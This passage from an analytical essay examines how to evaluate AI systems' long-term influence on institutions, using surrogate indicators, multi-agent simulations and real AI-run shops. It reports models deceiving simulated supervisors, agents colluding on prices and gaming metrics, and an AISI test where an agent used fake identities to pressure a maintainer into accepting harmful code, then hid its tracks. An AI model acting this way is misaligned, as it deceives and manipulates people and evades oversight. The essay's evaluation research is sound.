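All four indicators take months to appear, so they could shorten a ten-year study but would not fit into a one-day test. They can also look good in a campaign that fails. Most of the window-cord petitioners stayed together for almost ten years, yet the court struck down the rule.

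To test these indicators, researchers would need dated records of many completed campaigns, including abandoned ones, and of the decisions that followed years later. Witness lists from hearings, public comments and agency documents could provide much of the data on invitations, co-signatories and citations, but most referrals are private. The lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed already have four years of outcomes, but most were under way before the study began, so its first measurements wouldn't really be early.

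The records would also have to cover each group's budget, age and contacts before the campaign, because good contacts may bring a group both more invitations and more wins. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes like this make surrogates overstate long-term effects. In the invented example, invited groups are 40 percentage points more likely to gain influence. If the invitation itself accounts for only 10 of those points, the training programme will raise influence by 2 points instead of the predicted 8.

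Better records may not solve this problem. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, that let researchers compare estimates from ordinary records with experimental results. Even sophisticated statistical methods often gave biased estimates from the records, sometimes with the wrong sign. Researchers would therefore also need experiments in which they help randomly chosen organisations and follow them for years. To learn an index from experiments alone, they need at least as many long experiments as the index has components. These indicators would require at least four, and a precise estimate would require many more.

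If evaluators had enough past cases, they could also test the decisions an index leads to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared several launch rules on 123 past experiments before adopting a new metric. Evaluators could similarly use past campaigns to check which early indicator would have identified the most influential groups.

Google's method of switching both groups to the same treatment could also help. With everyone's consent, some organisations could send officials AI-written analysis for six months while others sent analysis by their own staff. Then all of them would send work of the same kind and quality. Any remaining difference in how officials treated the two sets of organisations would reflect what the officials had learned from the earlier work.

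### When the campaigner is an AI system

An early indicator that predicts later outcomes for human staff may not do so when an AI system replaces them, so it needs to be tested again. When a busy expert answers an official's questions at short notice, the official learns that the expert cares about the issue. An AI system can answer everyone immediately, so its quick reply is much weaker evidence of commitment. Officials may invite the system's operator back because the service is convenient, without giving the operator's views any more weight.

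AI systems may also fall outside the range of the human data. A system that contacts 10,000 organisations might collect more co-signatories than any past campaign. If many groups use the same model, one widely reported error could damage all their reputations at once, whereas groups with separate staff usually make separate mistakes. The developer may replace the model during a campaign, so an invitation earned by one version is used to predict the influence of another.

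The error could go in either direction. An AI system built into an agency's own drafting software might influence many decisions without anyone inviting or citing it. The invented agency shows how far a prediction based on repeat invitations could be from the truth:

| Case | Groups invited back | Predicted to gain influence | Actually gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 32% | 32% |
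| AI brings more invitations, which mean as much as before | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AI brings more invitations, but only 40% of invited groups gain influence | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| AI raises every group's chance by 15 points without affecting invitations | 30% | 32% | 47% |
| AI gets extra invitations that have no effect on influence | 80% | 52% | 32% |

In the third case, AI improves the early indicator but reduces the final influence, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. To detect such errors, researchers could randomly assign organisations to use AI or human staff, then compare the final influence of organisations from the two groups that had the same early indicators. Athey and colleagues tested surrogacy in Riverside in much the same way. Researchers must wait for the final outcome at least once to run this test.

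The last case in the table can arise when a campaigner tries to raise the indicator itself. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product. Clickbait draws clicks from people who aren't interested, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar problem with return visits. Suppose users who come back after seven days tend to be active after 60. A company can raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making the service more useful.

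If a group knows that its funder counts repeat invitations, it could ask friendly offices to invite it back, and allied groups could agree to cite one another. Developers could make the problem worse by using reinforcement learning to reward an AI system for these indicators, since the system would then learn whatever raises them most easily.

Using several indicators makes gaming harder, as Athey and colleagues point out, because a tactic like clickbait may raise clicks without keeping people on the website. But a small circle of allies could inflate co-signatures, referrals and citations at once. Workshop participants preferred simple surrogates because decision-makers need to understand why a number changed, but a simple formula is easier to game. An evaluator could keep some indicators secret and exclude them from training, and give more weight to those that require effort or risk from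 other people, such as a referral from an official who previously refused to recommend the group.

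## Simulations that compress months of social life

Researchers have to build an index of early indicators from records of finished campaigns, and few such records exist for AI systems. Simulations can produce records much faster. Researchers place an AI system in an invented company or town, let software play most of the other people, and simulate weeks or months of events as fast as the computers allow. Reputations and alliances can form within a single test, but they resemble real ones only if the software reacts as people and institutions would.

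### How a simulated month passes

These simulations rely on a simulated clock, a program that moves the date forward once every agent has acted. Language models have no built-in sense of time, so the date has to be given to them as text. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child chooses between a small treat now and a larger one later. Its agents "wait" by reading that another minute has passed.

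A language model playing a supervisor, supplier or voter can answer in seconds, which nearly eliminates the waiting time $L$ that took up most of the invented campaign.

Researchers can't speed up human participants this way, but they can describe a history to them instead of having them live through months of it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants that start work without being asked. They simulated seven to ten days of each assistant's work with users played by AI, and separately had 30 people respond to scenarios. Such a study takes far less time than a real working relationship, but someone who only reads that an assistant overstepped last week hasn't been harmed by it.

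### Forty episodes with the same friend

*Lifelong-Sotopia* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) chained together 40 short episodes for each pair of characters. In one episode, two friends might disagree about which film to watch, and in another, one might ask the other for money. Each character had a private goal. After every episode, GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on how believable it had been and how far it had achieved its goal.

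The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. When they received the full text of every earlier episode, both scores fell over time for all three, most steeply for GPT-4o. Characters mixed up the current episode with old ones and sometimes confused their own goals with the other character's. The scoring rule made the fall in believability steeper because it deducted five points for each failure on an eight-item checklist, so two failures were enough to bring the score to zero.

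Goel and Zhu then replaced the full text with a summary of 200 to 300 words for each episode. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less. Most of the original decline therefore came from how the software stored past episodes, not from the length of the relationship. An evaluator who had tried only the full-text version might have concluded that these models couldn't sustain a friendship.

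But characters could handle many of the episodes without remembering anything, so Goel and Zhu wrote five harder ones that depended on earlier events. Believability held up, but goal completion dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9 for the models with summaries. GPT-4o scored 5.9 with no memory, so memory of the whole friendship raised its score by only one point.

Human players kept their high scores. One learned in episode 15 that the other character was a graphic designer with many drawings to finish. In episode 44, the player needed to borrow $3,000, offered to help with the drawings and got $2,000 instead of the $500 the character would usually offer. The people played against AI characters, so this shows they could use a shared history to influence a language model, but a real friend might have reacted differently.

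### A supervisor with a trust score

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the relationship between an AI consultant and a client's manager. The consultant completes 14 linked tasks for a start-up, from analysing the market to planning the launch, with up to three attempts at each. The manager, played by GPT-5-mini, reviews every attempt and updates its trust in the consultant on a scale from −1 to 1, starting at 0. About half the time, a random event adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. Afterwards, an AI auditor, GPT-5, reads the whole history and flags deceptive replies.

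Xu and colleagues ran 11 models 20 times each. These six show the range:

| Model | Replies flagged as deceptive | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 79% | −0.90 |

Across all 11 models, deception and trust have a correlation of about −0.8. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but part of this result comes from their own instructions. The researchers told the supervisor to treat repeated misrepresentation as a serious breach and warned that trust might be hard to recover afterwards. They also told both the supervisor and the auditor to count outside data presented as the company's own as deception. The correlation therefore shows that the supervisor largely followed its instructions, not how quickly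 a human manager would lose trust. Exceptions such as gpt-oss-120b may be more informative. It deceived more often than GPT-4o but kept far more trust, so the supervisor must have missed or forgiven much of what the auditor found.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the auditor needed the whole history. For four models, they compared its verdicts with those of an auditor that saw only the step after each event. The auditor with the full history found deception rates 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points higher, because some omissions became visible only later, but the models' ranking stayed the same. When three models planned a student hackathon instead of advising a start-up, their deception rates were 21 to 25 points higher, but their ranking was also unchanged. A shorter audit or a different set of tasks may therefore be good enough for ranking models, even if it gives a poor estimate of how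 often they deceive.

GPT-4o's rate of 64% is also more than double its 29% on DeceptionBench, a short test. Xu and colleagues present this gap as evidence that short tests miss deception. But the two tests use different tasks and scoring, so interaction length may explain only part of the gap.

### From one board game to a town

Tests with two agents can't include coalitions. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an early AI system that had to form them. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances privately and can break their promises. Cicero negotiated with human players, but an alliance could last no longer than the game.

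Later simulations gave agents more time together. In 2023, Smallville, a simulated town built by Stanford researchers, ran for up to seven simulated days. Project Sid, a 2024 simulation, put agents into the game Minecraft for four hours, or 12 days of game time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own simulation, which ran for 15 days.

Emergence World is a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents can talk, trade, steal, set fires and vote on new rules. Agents die if they run out of energy. Akkil and colleagues call the simulation's 15 days "real-time" in some parts of the paper and "simulated time" in another. The town's clock follows New York's, so the simulation probably saved little calendar time. The agents still did a lot each day. In one town, two Claude agents took 8,168 actions between them, or about 270 a day each if both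 were active throughout.

Akkil and colleagues built five copies of the town with the same rules and roles. Four each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed all four models:

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the town collapsed | A few proposals |
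| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very few | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most active, with approval near 55% |

The peaceful Claude town also had the most verified deception. On 18 occasions, its agents told others they had run out of credits and needed a gift, when the town's records showed they still had some. An evaluator who counted only crimes would have missed this.

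The comparison between vendors uses one reported run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and write that the general outcome was consistent but the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better. As in the music market, each town counts as one trial, however many agents live in it. The models were mostly cheaper versions, so the vendors' strongest models might have behaved differently.

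Akkil and colleagues conclude that intelligence over long periods is "not the same construct" as intelligence on short tasks. Testing this claim would require checking how well many models' short-test scores predict what happens in their towns. The large differences among the five towns show only that the choice of model matters. Some results even count against the claim, since the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict the final outcome.

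The mixed town supports the claim better. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. If that difference is reliable, testing a model only among its own copies could give a very misleading picture of how it behaves among other models. But the lower figure comes from three agents in one run, and the higher one from a town that was collapsing. The rate for Gemini agents fell much less, from 5.3% to 4.2%.

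### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench, by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has an AI system run a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, in which the AI system manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. The new version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

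In August 2026, Andon Labs reported a simulated competition in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure depends on what the rivals did, so it isn't comparable with scores from agents that ran the business alone.

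The agents could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. A short negotiation test that ended once the agents had agreed would have recorded cooperation and missed the later undercutting.

But even a year can be too short. The final balance includes profits from price fixing but not a penalty a court might impose three years later. A supplier's goodwill adds to the score only if it saves or earns money before the year ends. An agent that knows the end is near has the same reason to cheat as the weak chain store in the last town.

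### The rules that designers write in

Every simulation needs rules for how trust changes, who remembers what, and what institutions allow. Designers choose these rules, and they can affect the result as much as the AI system does:

| Simulation | How trust changes | Who remembers | What the institution allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong-Sotopia | No explicit rule; AI characters react to what they remember | Both characters, from full text or summaries | There is no institution, and each pair's type of relationship is fixed |
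| LH-Deception | An AI supervisor follows written instructions | The supervisor, with the last seven exchanges in full and earlier ones in summary | All 14 tasks go ahead, however low trust falls |
| Emergence World | Agents label their own relationships | Every agent, through an event log, diaries and relationship records | A 70% vote can change rules, move resources or remove an agent |

Suppose that a supervisor's trust rises by 0.05 after each honest report and falls by $d$ after each lie, and that the supervisor catches every lie. An agent gains trust over time only if the share of its reports that are honest is greater than

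$$\frac{d}{0.05 + d}.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, the agent must be honest more than 67% of the time to gain trust, and if $d$ is 0.45, more than 90%. An agent that is honest 80% of the time would gain 0.2 over ten reports under the lenient rule and lose 0.5 under the strict one. The designer's choice of $d$ therefore determines whether this agent ends up trusted. A more honest agent would still do better than a less honest one under either rule, which is another reason to have more confidence in rankings than in absolute results.

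The simulated marshmallow test shows how strongly a written rule can affect an agent's behavior. Manakina and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in all 19,200 runs and changed only its instructions and surroundings. Telling the agent it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in during any minute by 66. If an "adult" had a 0.1% chance of giving in each minute, about 98% of "adults" would last 19 minutes, compared with 30% of "children". When the researchers removed the descriptions of age and appetite, almost every agent waited to the end.

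An evaluator who simulates a regulator faces the same problem. If the instructions describe officials as cautious, the agency will probably act cautiously, and a campaign's failure may reflect that description more than the campaigner's ability. Voting rules also affect the results. Ten copies of Claude could easily reach 70% agreement, but the mixed town often couldn't, and it might have passed many more proposals under a simple majority rule.

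Simulation designers also choose what to leave out. A real client could dismiss a consultant after the third false report, but the simulated supervisor had to keep working with the AI. Many real colleagues would have forgotten the details or changed jobs by the fourteenth task.

### What simulations can do that real campaigns can't

Despite these problems, simulations allow a degree of control that no study of real campaigns can match. Xu and colleagues could give every model the same sequence of crises, repeat it 20 times, and change only how urgent an event was. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose to 65% under high pressure, then fell to 51% under critical pressure. Xu and colleagues suggest that extreme pressure prompted GPT-4o to remind itself to be honest, but the fall is small enough to be chance. More simulated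 runs could easily settle the question.

Simulated societies can also fail without hurting anyone, as when two of Akkil and colleagues' towns lost their entire populations. Evaluators can let a simulated campaign bribe officials or break up a coalition, then look for early warning signs. They couldn't ethically do this to a real agency. Even if the simulation's percentages are wrong, such a test can reveal a tactic that nobody had considered.

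A simulation can also show which assumptions matter. Suppose an evaluator runs it with simulated officials who forgive quickly, slowly or never. If the AI system gains influence in every case, the evaluator doesn't need to know how quickly real officials forgive. If the result changes, the evaluator knows to measure that.

### Comparisons with real people

Most of the existing checks compare AI judges with human ones. Three experts labelled 155 replies from LH-Deception, and the auditor agreed with them with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The auditor is therefore a reasonable guide to what people would call deception in these transcripts. AI judges can be much less accurate elsewhere. In Emergence World's mixed town, a classifier flagged 28 actions as deceptive, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12 of them. Some of the others were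 true reports of thefts and fires.

Reacting to events as a person would is harder than judging a transcript, and the evidence on whether AI can do it is less encouraging. The 30 people in Oh and colleagues' study lost trust sharply after an assistant once took either more or less initiative than they wanted, even when its work was correct, and later good behaviour didn't always restore that trust. In the simulated version, AI judges' trust ratings barely responded to such missteps and mostly followed how well the assistant had done the task. An evaluator who relied on these ratings could approve an assistant that real users would soon stop trusting.

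The closest comparison with a real group is the AI rerun of the music market, which covered one website and a simple choice. Most models followed the crowd far more than people had. Lifelong-Sotopia, LH-Deception and Emergence World did not try to reproduce the history of an actual friendship, company or town, so they provide no evidence that simulated months unfold like real ones.

Human data could make the simulations more realistic. The persuasion experiments measured how much of a chatbot's effect remained weeks or months later. A designer could adjust simulated officials until the effect on their opinions faded at a similar rate, instead of letting them remember every argument perfectly.

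The 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed could provide a harder test. If simulated versions of the same issues led to policy change 80% of the time, instead of the real 41%, the simulated officials would be too easy to persuade. The simulation would also have to predict which policies changed, because a program that picked issues at random could match the 41%. Issues decided after the models' training ended would be preferable, since older outcomes may be in the models' training data.

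Evaluators can also repeat a simulated test in the real world to see whether the results hold. In one such trial, an AI system ran a small shop with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this as the logical next step after Vending-Bench.

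## AI agents and people observed in real settings

Anthropic and Andon Labs followed the simulated vending machine with a real one, whose customers could get bored, invent new tricks or tell colleagues what had worked. Projects like this produce case reports, which describe events in one place without a comparison group. A case report can establish what happened and in what order, but not how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, or how events would have gone with a different model or a person in charge. People also prefer to write up surprising events, so a collection of case reports can make rare failures and successes look common.

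### A shop in Anthropic's office

According to Anthropic, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop for the company's San Francisco staff for about a month in the first half of 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers usually tried to fool the agents several times a day at each site. During one promotion, a customer persuaded an agent to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of that credit. After someone questioned whether the promotion was affordable,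 the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. The machines' results therefore partly reflect human oversight.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Almost everything else had changed too:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a manager and a maker of custom merchandise |
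| Tools | Included basic web search | Added customer records, purchase costs, a web browser and payment links |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| Customers | New to the shop | Many had months of practice |

Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and acknowledges no clean line between the phases, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The manager, another Claude agent, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager.

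The customers also changed. After months of haggling, employees grew tired of asking for discounts, which would have helped the accounts even if Claudius had learned nothing. Some tried other tricks. One offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents agreed until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed it and announced that a member of staff had become chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. An evaluator who repeated the same haggling test every month could have recorded steady progress and missed both weaknesses.

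When employees lost interest in testing the shop, Anthropic brought in reporters from the Wall Street Journal. The reporters manipulated its AI agent into giving away the entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This suggests that a quiet month among familiar customers is weak evidence of how an agent will cope with new ones. It doesn't show how well the newer set-up resisted manipulation, because the reporters tried the set-ups from both phases.

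In June 2026, after the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office had operated for about a year, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company operates the machine, and he gave no accounts to support his judgment. About 25 Fortune journalists had just tried to break another Andon Labs agent. It rejected an order backed by a forged letter, but when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the deadline, and the goods arrived just in time.

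### Luna and her employees

Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a landlord and staff. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

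After five months, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted on Slashdot. Rent for those months was $37,500, so how much of the loss reflects Luna's decisions depends heavily on whether the rent came out of that money. Luna's forecast was wrong either way, but an evaluator had to wait three months to learn this.

In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and that someone had to remind the agent of it before the dismissal. A test lasting an afternoon could have shown that Luna can write a sensible attendance policy, but it could hardly have shown whether Luna would apply the policy through months of late arrivals.

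The remaining staff have learned when to ignore Luna. One shop assistant, Felix Carson, sometimes disregards requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off, but he has also said it's almost as if he runs the store himself and the AI has a checklist. Judging Luna's influence over the shop from a log of its instructions would therefore overestimate it.

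Petersson says his company's businesses have no human decision-makers, but the SFGate reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Legally, the employees work for Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, and the founders signed the lease. Luna can hire people only because its operator has the legal standing to employ them.

### Goals pursued in public

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives models from several companies access to computers, the internet and a shared chat. It began with four agents, which had persistent memory and worked on goals for weeks at a time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. The agents can email strangers, post on social media and build websites. AI Digest set 16 goals between April and December 2025, and describes the results as "existence proofs" of what agents can do with a lot of autonomy (AI Digest's *What did we learn from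 the AI Village in 2025?*). The term is suitably modest, since one success shows that agents can do something, but not how reliably they do it.

In November 2025 the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. After 11 days they had sent more than 120 marketing emails and seen some early signs of interest, according to a summary in the project's log on the AI Digest website. They had spent most of their time on software bugs and login problems, so the project provided little evidence of whether they could win over the public. A language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it might contain mistakes. Anyone counting the agents' successes would need to check with the people who received the emails.

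In 2026 the organisers also repeated an earlier goal, raising money for charity. They ran newer models for a similar number of hours and gave them full autonomy. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and the organisers thought they performed more impressively than the year before. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the agents nevertheless raised less money, and one likely reason is that a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty.

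An evaluator who scored the websites and the video would probably have predicted a better result. But the fundraiser also depended on donors, whose interest had changed since the first attempt for reasons outside the agents' control. Comparing the two fundraisers doesn't show how much novelty mattered, because the models also differed and any help from people in the first attempt could explain part of the gap.

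The Village's organisers also help the agents in less obvious ways, by choosing their goals, deciding which models take part and setting their working hours. Within about a month in autumn 2025, the organisers extended the working day to four hours, removed Grok 4, set the puzzle-game goal and added GPT-5.1, so the agents' progress over that month was partly due to the organisers.

### Winning a maintainer's trust

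Anyone can read the code of open-source software and offer to improve it. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept, often from people they have never met. A maintainer who trusts the wrong contributor can expose a very large number of users to harm.

XZ Utils, a widely used set of programs for compressing files, had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid and struggling to keep up. A contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually earned his trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the sequence from public records:

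| Date | Event | Months since first contribution |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan offers a first, harmless change | 0 |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts one of Tan's changes | 3 |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer | 6 to 8 |
| June 2022 | Collin describes Tan as practically a co-maintainer | 8 |
| December 2022 | Tan adds changes directly | 14 |
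| March 2023 | Tan publishes a new version of the software | 17 |
| February 2024 | Tan hides malicious code in the software | 28 |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund, an outside developer, discovers it | 29 |

The complaining accounts had no other visible history on the internet and were probably fake. But Tan, whom they supported, had already been doing useful work for six months when the complaints began. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone else's approval. The malicious code reached test versions of some Linux systems, but people removed it quickly, apparently before anyone could exploit it (LWN, *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*).

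Tan behaved like the opportunists in the reputation models, who stay honest until they can gain enough by cheating. The clean record lasted 847 days, and the attack lasted 34 days before Freund reported it. An inspection on a random day in those 881 days would have had about a 4% chance of falling after the attack began, and it might have missed the hidden code even then. Some of the changes from mid-2023 look suspicious in hindsight, but they could have been ordinary improvements.

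In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar within four days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, allowed them onto the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept harmful code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

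Both campaigns used apparent supporters to put pressure on a volunteer, but only Tan had a record of useful work to support the request. This is consistent with the idea that reputation takes time to build, but two cases can't show that the record made the difference. The second maintainer may have had more time to look closely, or may have remembered XZ Utils. The agent also had very little time, because AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. The runs therefore can't show whether the agent would have kept up the pretence through two years of patient contributions, or whether it would have succeeded if it had.

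The XZ Utils case also has a selection problem. It is famous because the attacker gained trust and somebody then noticed the attack. Attackers whom maintainers turned away early would have attracted little attention, and attacks that are still hidden can't be in the record.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found actions beyond the test's limits in 10 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures look more like a measured rate, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

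The pressure on the maintainer was even rarer. If it had occurred in one of 43 independent runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 12%. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it might behave differently in a setting it knew was real. Outsiders also have to rely mainly on AISI's own account for now. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, although it plans an independent review by METR.

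### When the model changes before the study ends

Developers will probably replace an AI model before a year-long study of it ends. Project Vend had used three versions of Claude by December 2025. Andon Market's lease runs for three years, and the founders are optimistic about it because they expect AI models to improve. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the best model at the end of a year-long study would have a horizon eight times as long as the best one at the start.

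Claudius's tendency to give discounts too readily depended on the particular models and instructions used, and better prompts reduced it. Customers switch to new tricks when old ones stop working. This is mostly a fact about people, so it will probably hold for any version of Claude. Researchers running long studies could learn more by recording how people respond to an agent than by listing the errors of a model that will soon be obsolete.

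An agent's record can also outlast the model. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village's agents use their Google and GitHub accounts to leave handoff notes and lessons for later versions of themselves. Mistakes are passed on too, and an outdated note can mislead every agent that reads it. In AISI's test, agents inherited accounts from earlier ones within days, though nobody had planned it. Evaluators who give agents a blank memory and new accounts for each test will miss what a successor could do with its predecessor's contacts and reputation.

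For outsiders, the inherited record creates a problem of trust. Recall the official who starts with a 10% belief that a group is reliable and reaches about 90% after 20 clean checks. Suppose the group does its work with an AI system and replaces the model. The official thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is as reliable as the old one, and otherwise goes back to the original 10%. The new belief is

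$$0.5 \times 0.906 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.50,$$

which is about where ten checks would have left it. The swap wipes out half of the checks, or two and a half years of them at one a quarter. But if nobody tells the official about the swap, the belief stays at 90%, and the new model gets the benefit of a record it didn't earn. The same could happen if a trusted contributor's account passed to someone else.

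A bad record is easier to escape. The agent in AISI's test considered taking a new identity after its first ones drew suspicion, and an operator could rename a failing shop. To keep records informative, observers would need to know who controls an account and which model runs it.

Evaluators can't stop models from changing, but they could learn more from the changes by staggering them. Anthropic has machines in three cities, so it could install a new model in one randomly chosen machine at a time and keep the old model in the others. Comparing the machines in the same month would help separate the model's effect from customers' growing boredom. The comparison would still be rough, because there are only a few machines and employees in different offices can share their tricks.

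Petersson suggests another comparison, in which a company lets an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. The AI and the human manager would then face the same events, which no case report can offer. But customers and staff would react only to the human manager's decisions, so the AI could not gain or lose their trust.

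## Can the task-horizon trend be extended to institutional influence?

Developers replace AI models too often for evaluators to run a five-year study of each version, so evaluators might extrapolate from the time-horizon trend instead. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the doubling continues, we can calculate when the horizon will reach a working year, but it is much less clear what that date would mean for a group trying to change a law.

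### From a working week to a working year

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the projection is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 5.6 \times 3.6 \approx 20 \text{ months}.$$

Counting from November 2026, that would be the summer of 2028. At the older doubling time of six to seven months, it would take about three years.

Suppose a campaign needs 200 hours of work over five years, or about 46 minutes a week. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon could complete half of the self-contained, automatically scored tasks that take an expert a working year. It would complete more of the 200-hour tasks, about 93% if its success fell with task length as steeply as that of the invented agents used to explain METR's formula. So if the campaign's research and drafting resembled METR's tasks, one system could probably do all of that work.

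Officials, allies and judges would still make the decisions, so the campaign itself would not have a 93% chance of success, or even a 50% chance. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, so even a system that did the work instantly would shorten the five-year campaign by less than 2%. If the projection continued for those five years, the horizon would double almost 17 times, reaching about 2,000 working years by the time the campaign ended.

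### What has to carry over

A forecaster who extends the trend to influence campaigns has to assume that these campaigns require the same abilities as METR's tasks, that difficulty grows with working time, that feedback is available, and that other people's responses don't change.

The first assumption is risky because abilities can grow very unevenly. An Epoch AI essay, written when the best horizon was about an hour, cites an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If the task had been chess, a similar analysis would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, yet nobody would have trusted them to run a campaign. The example relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time.

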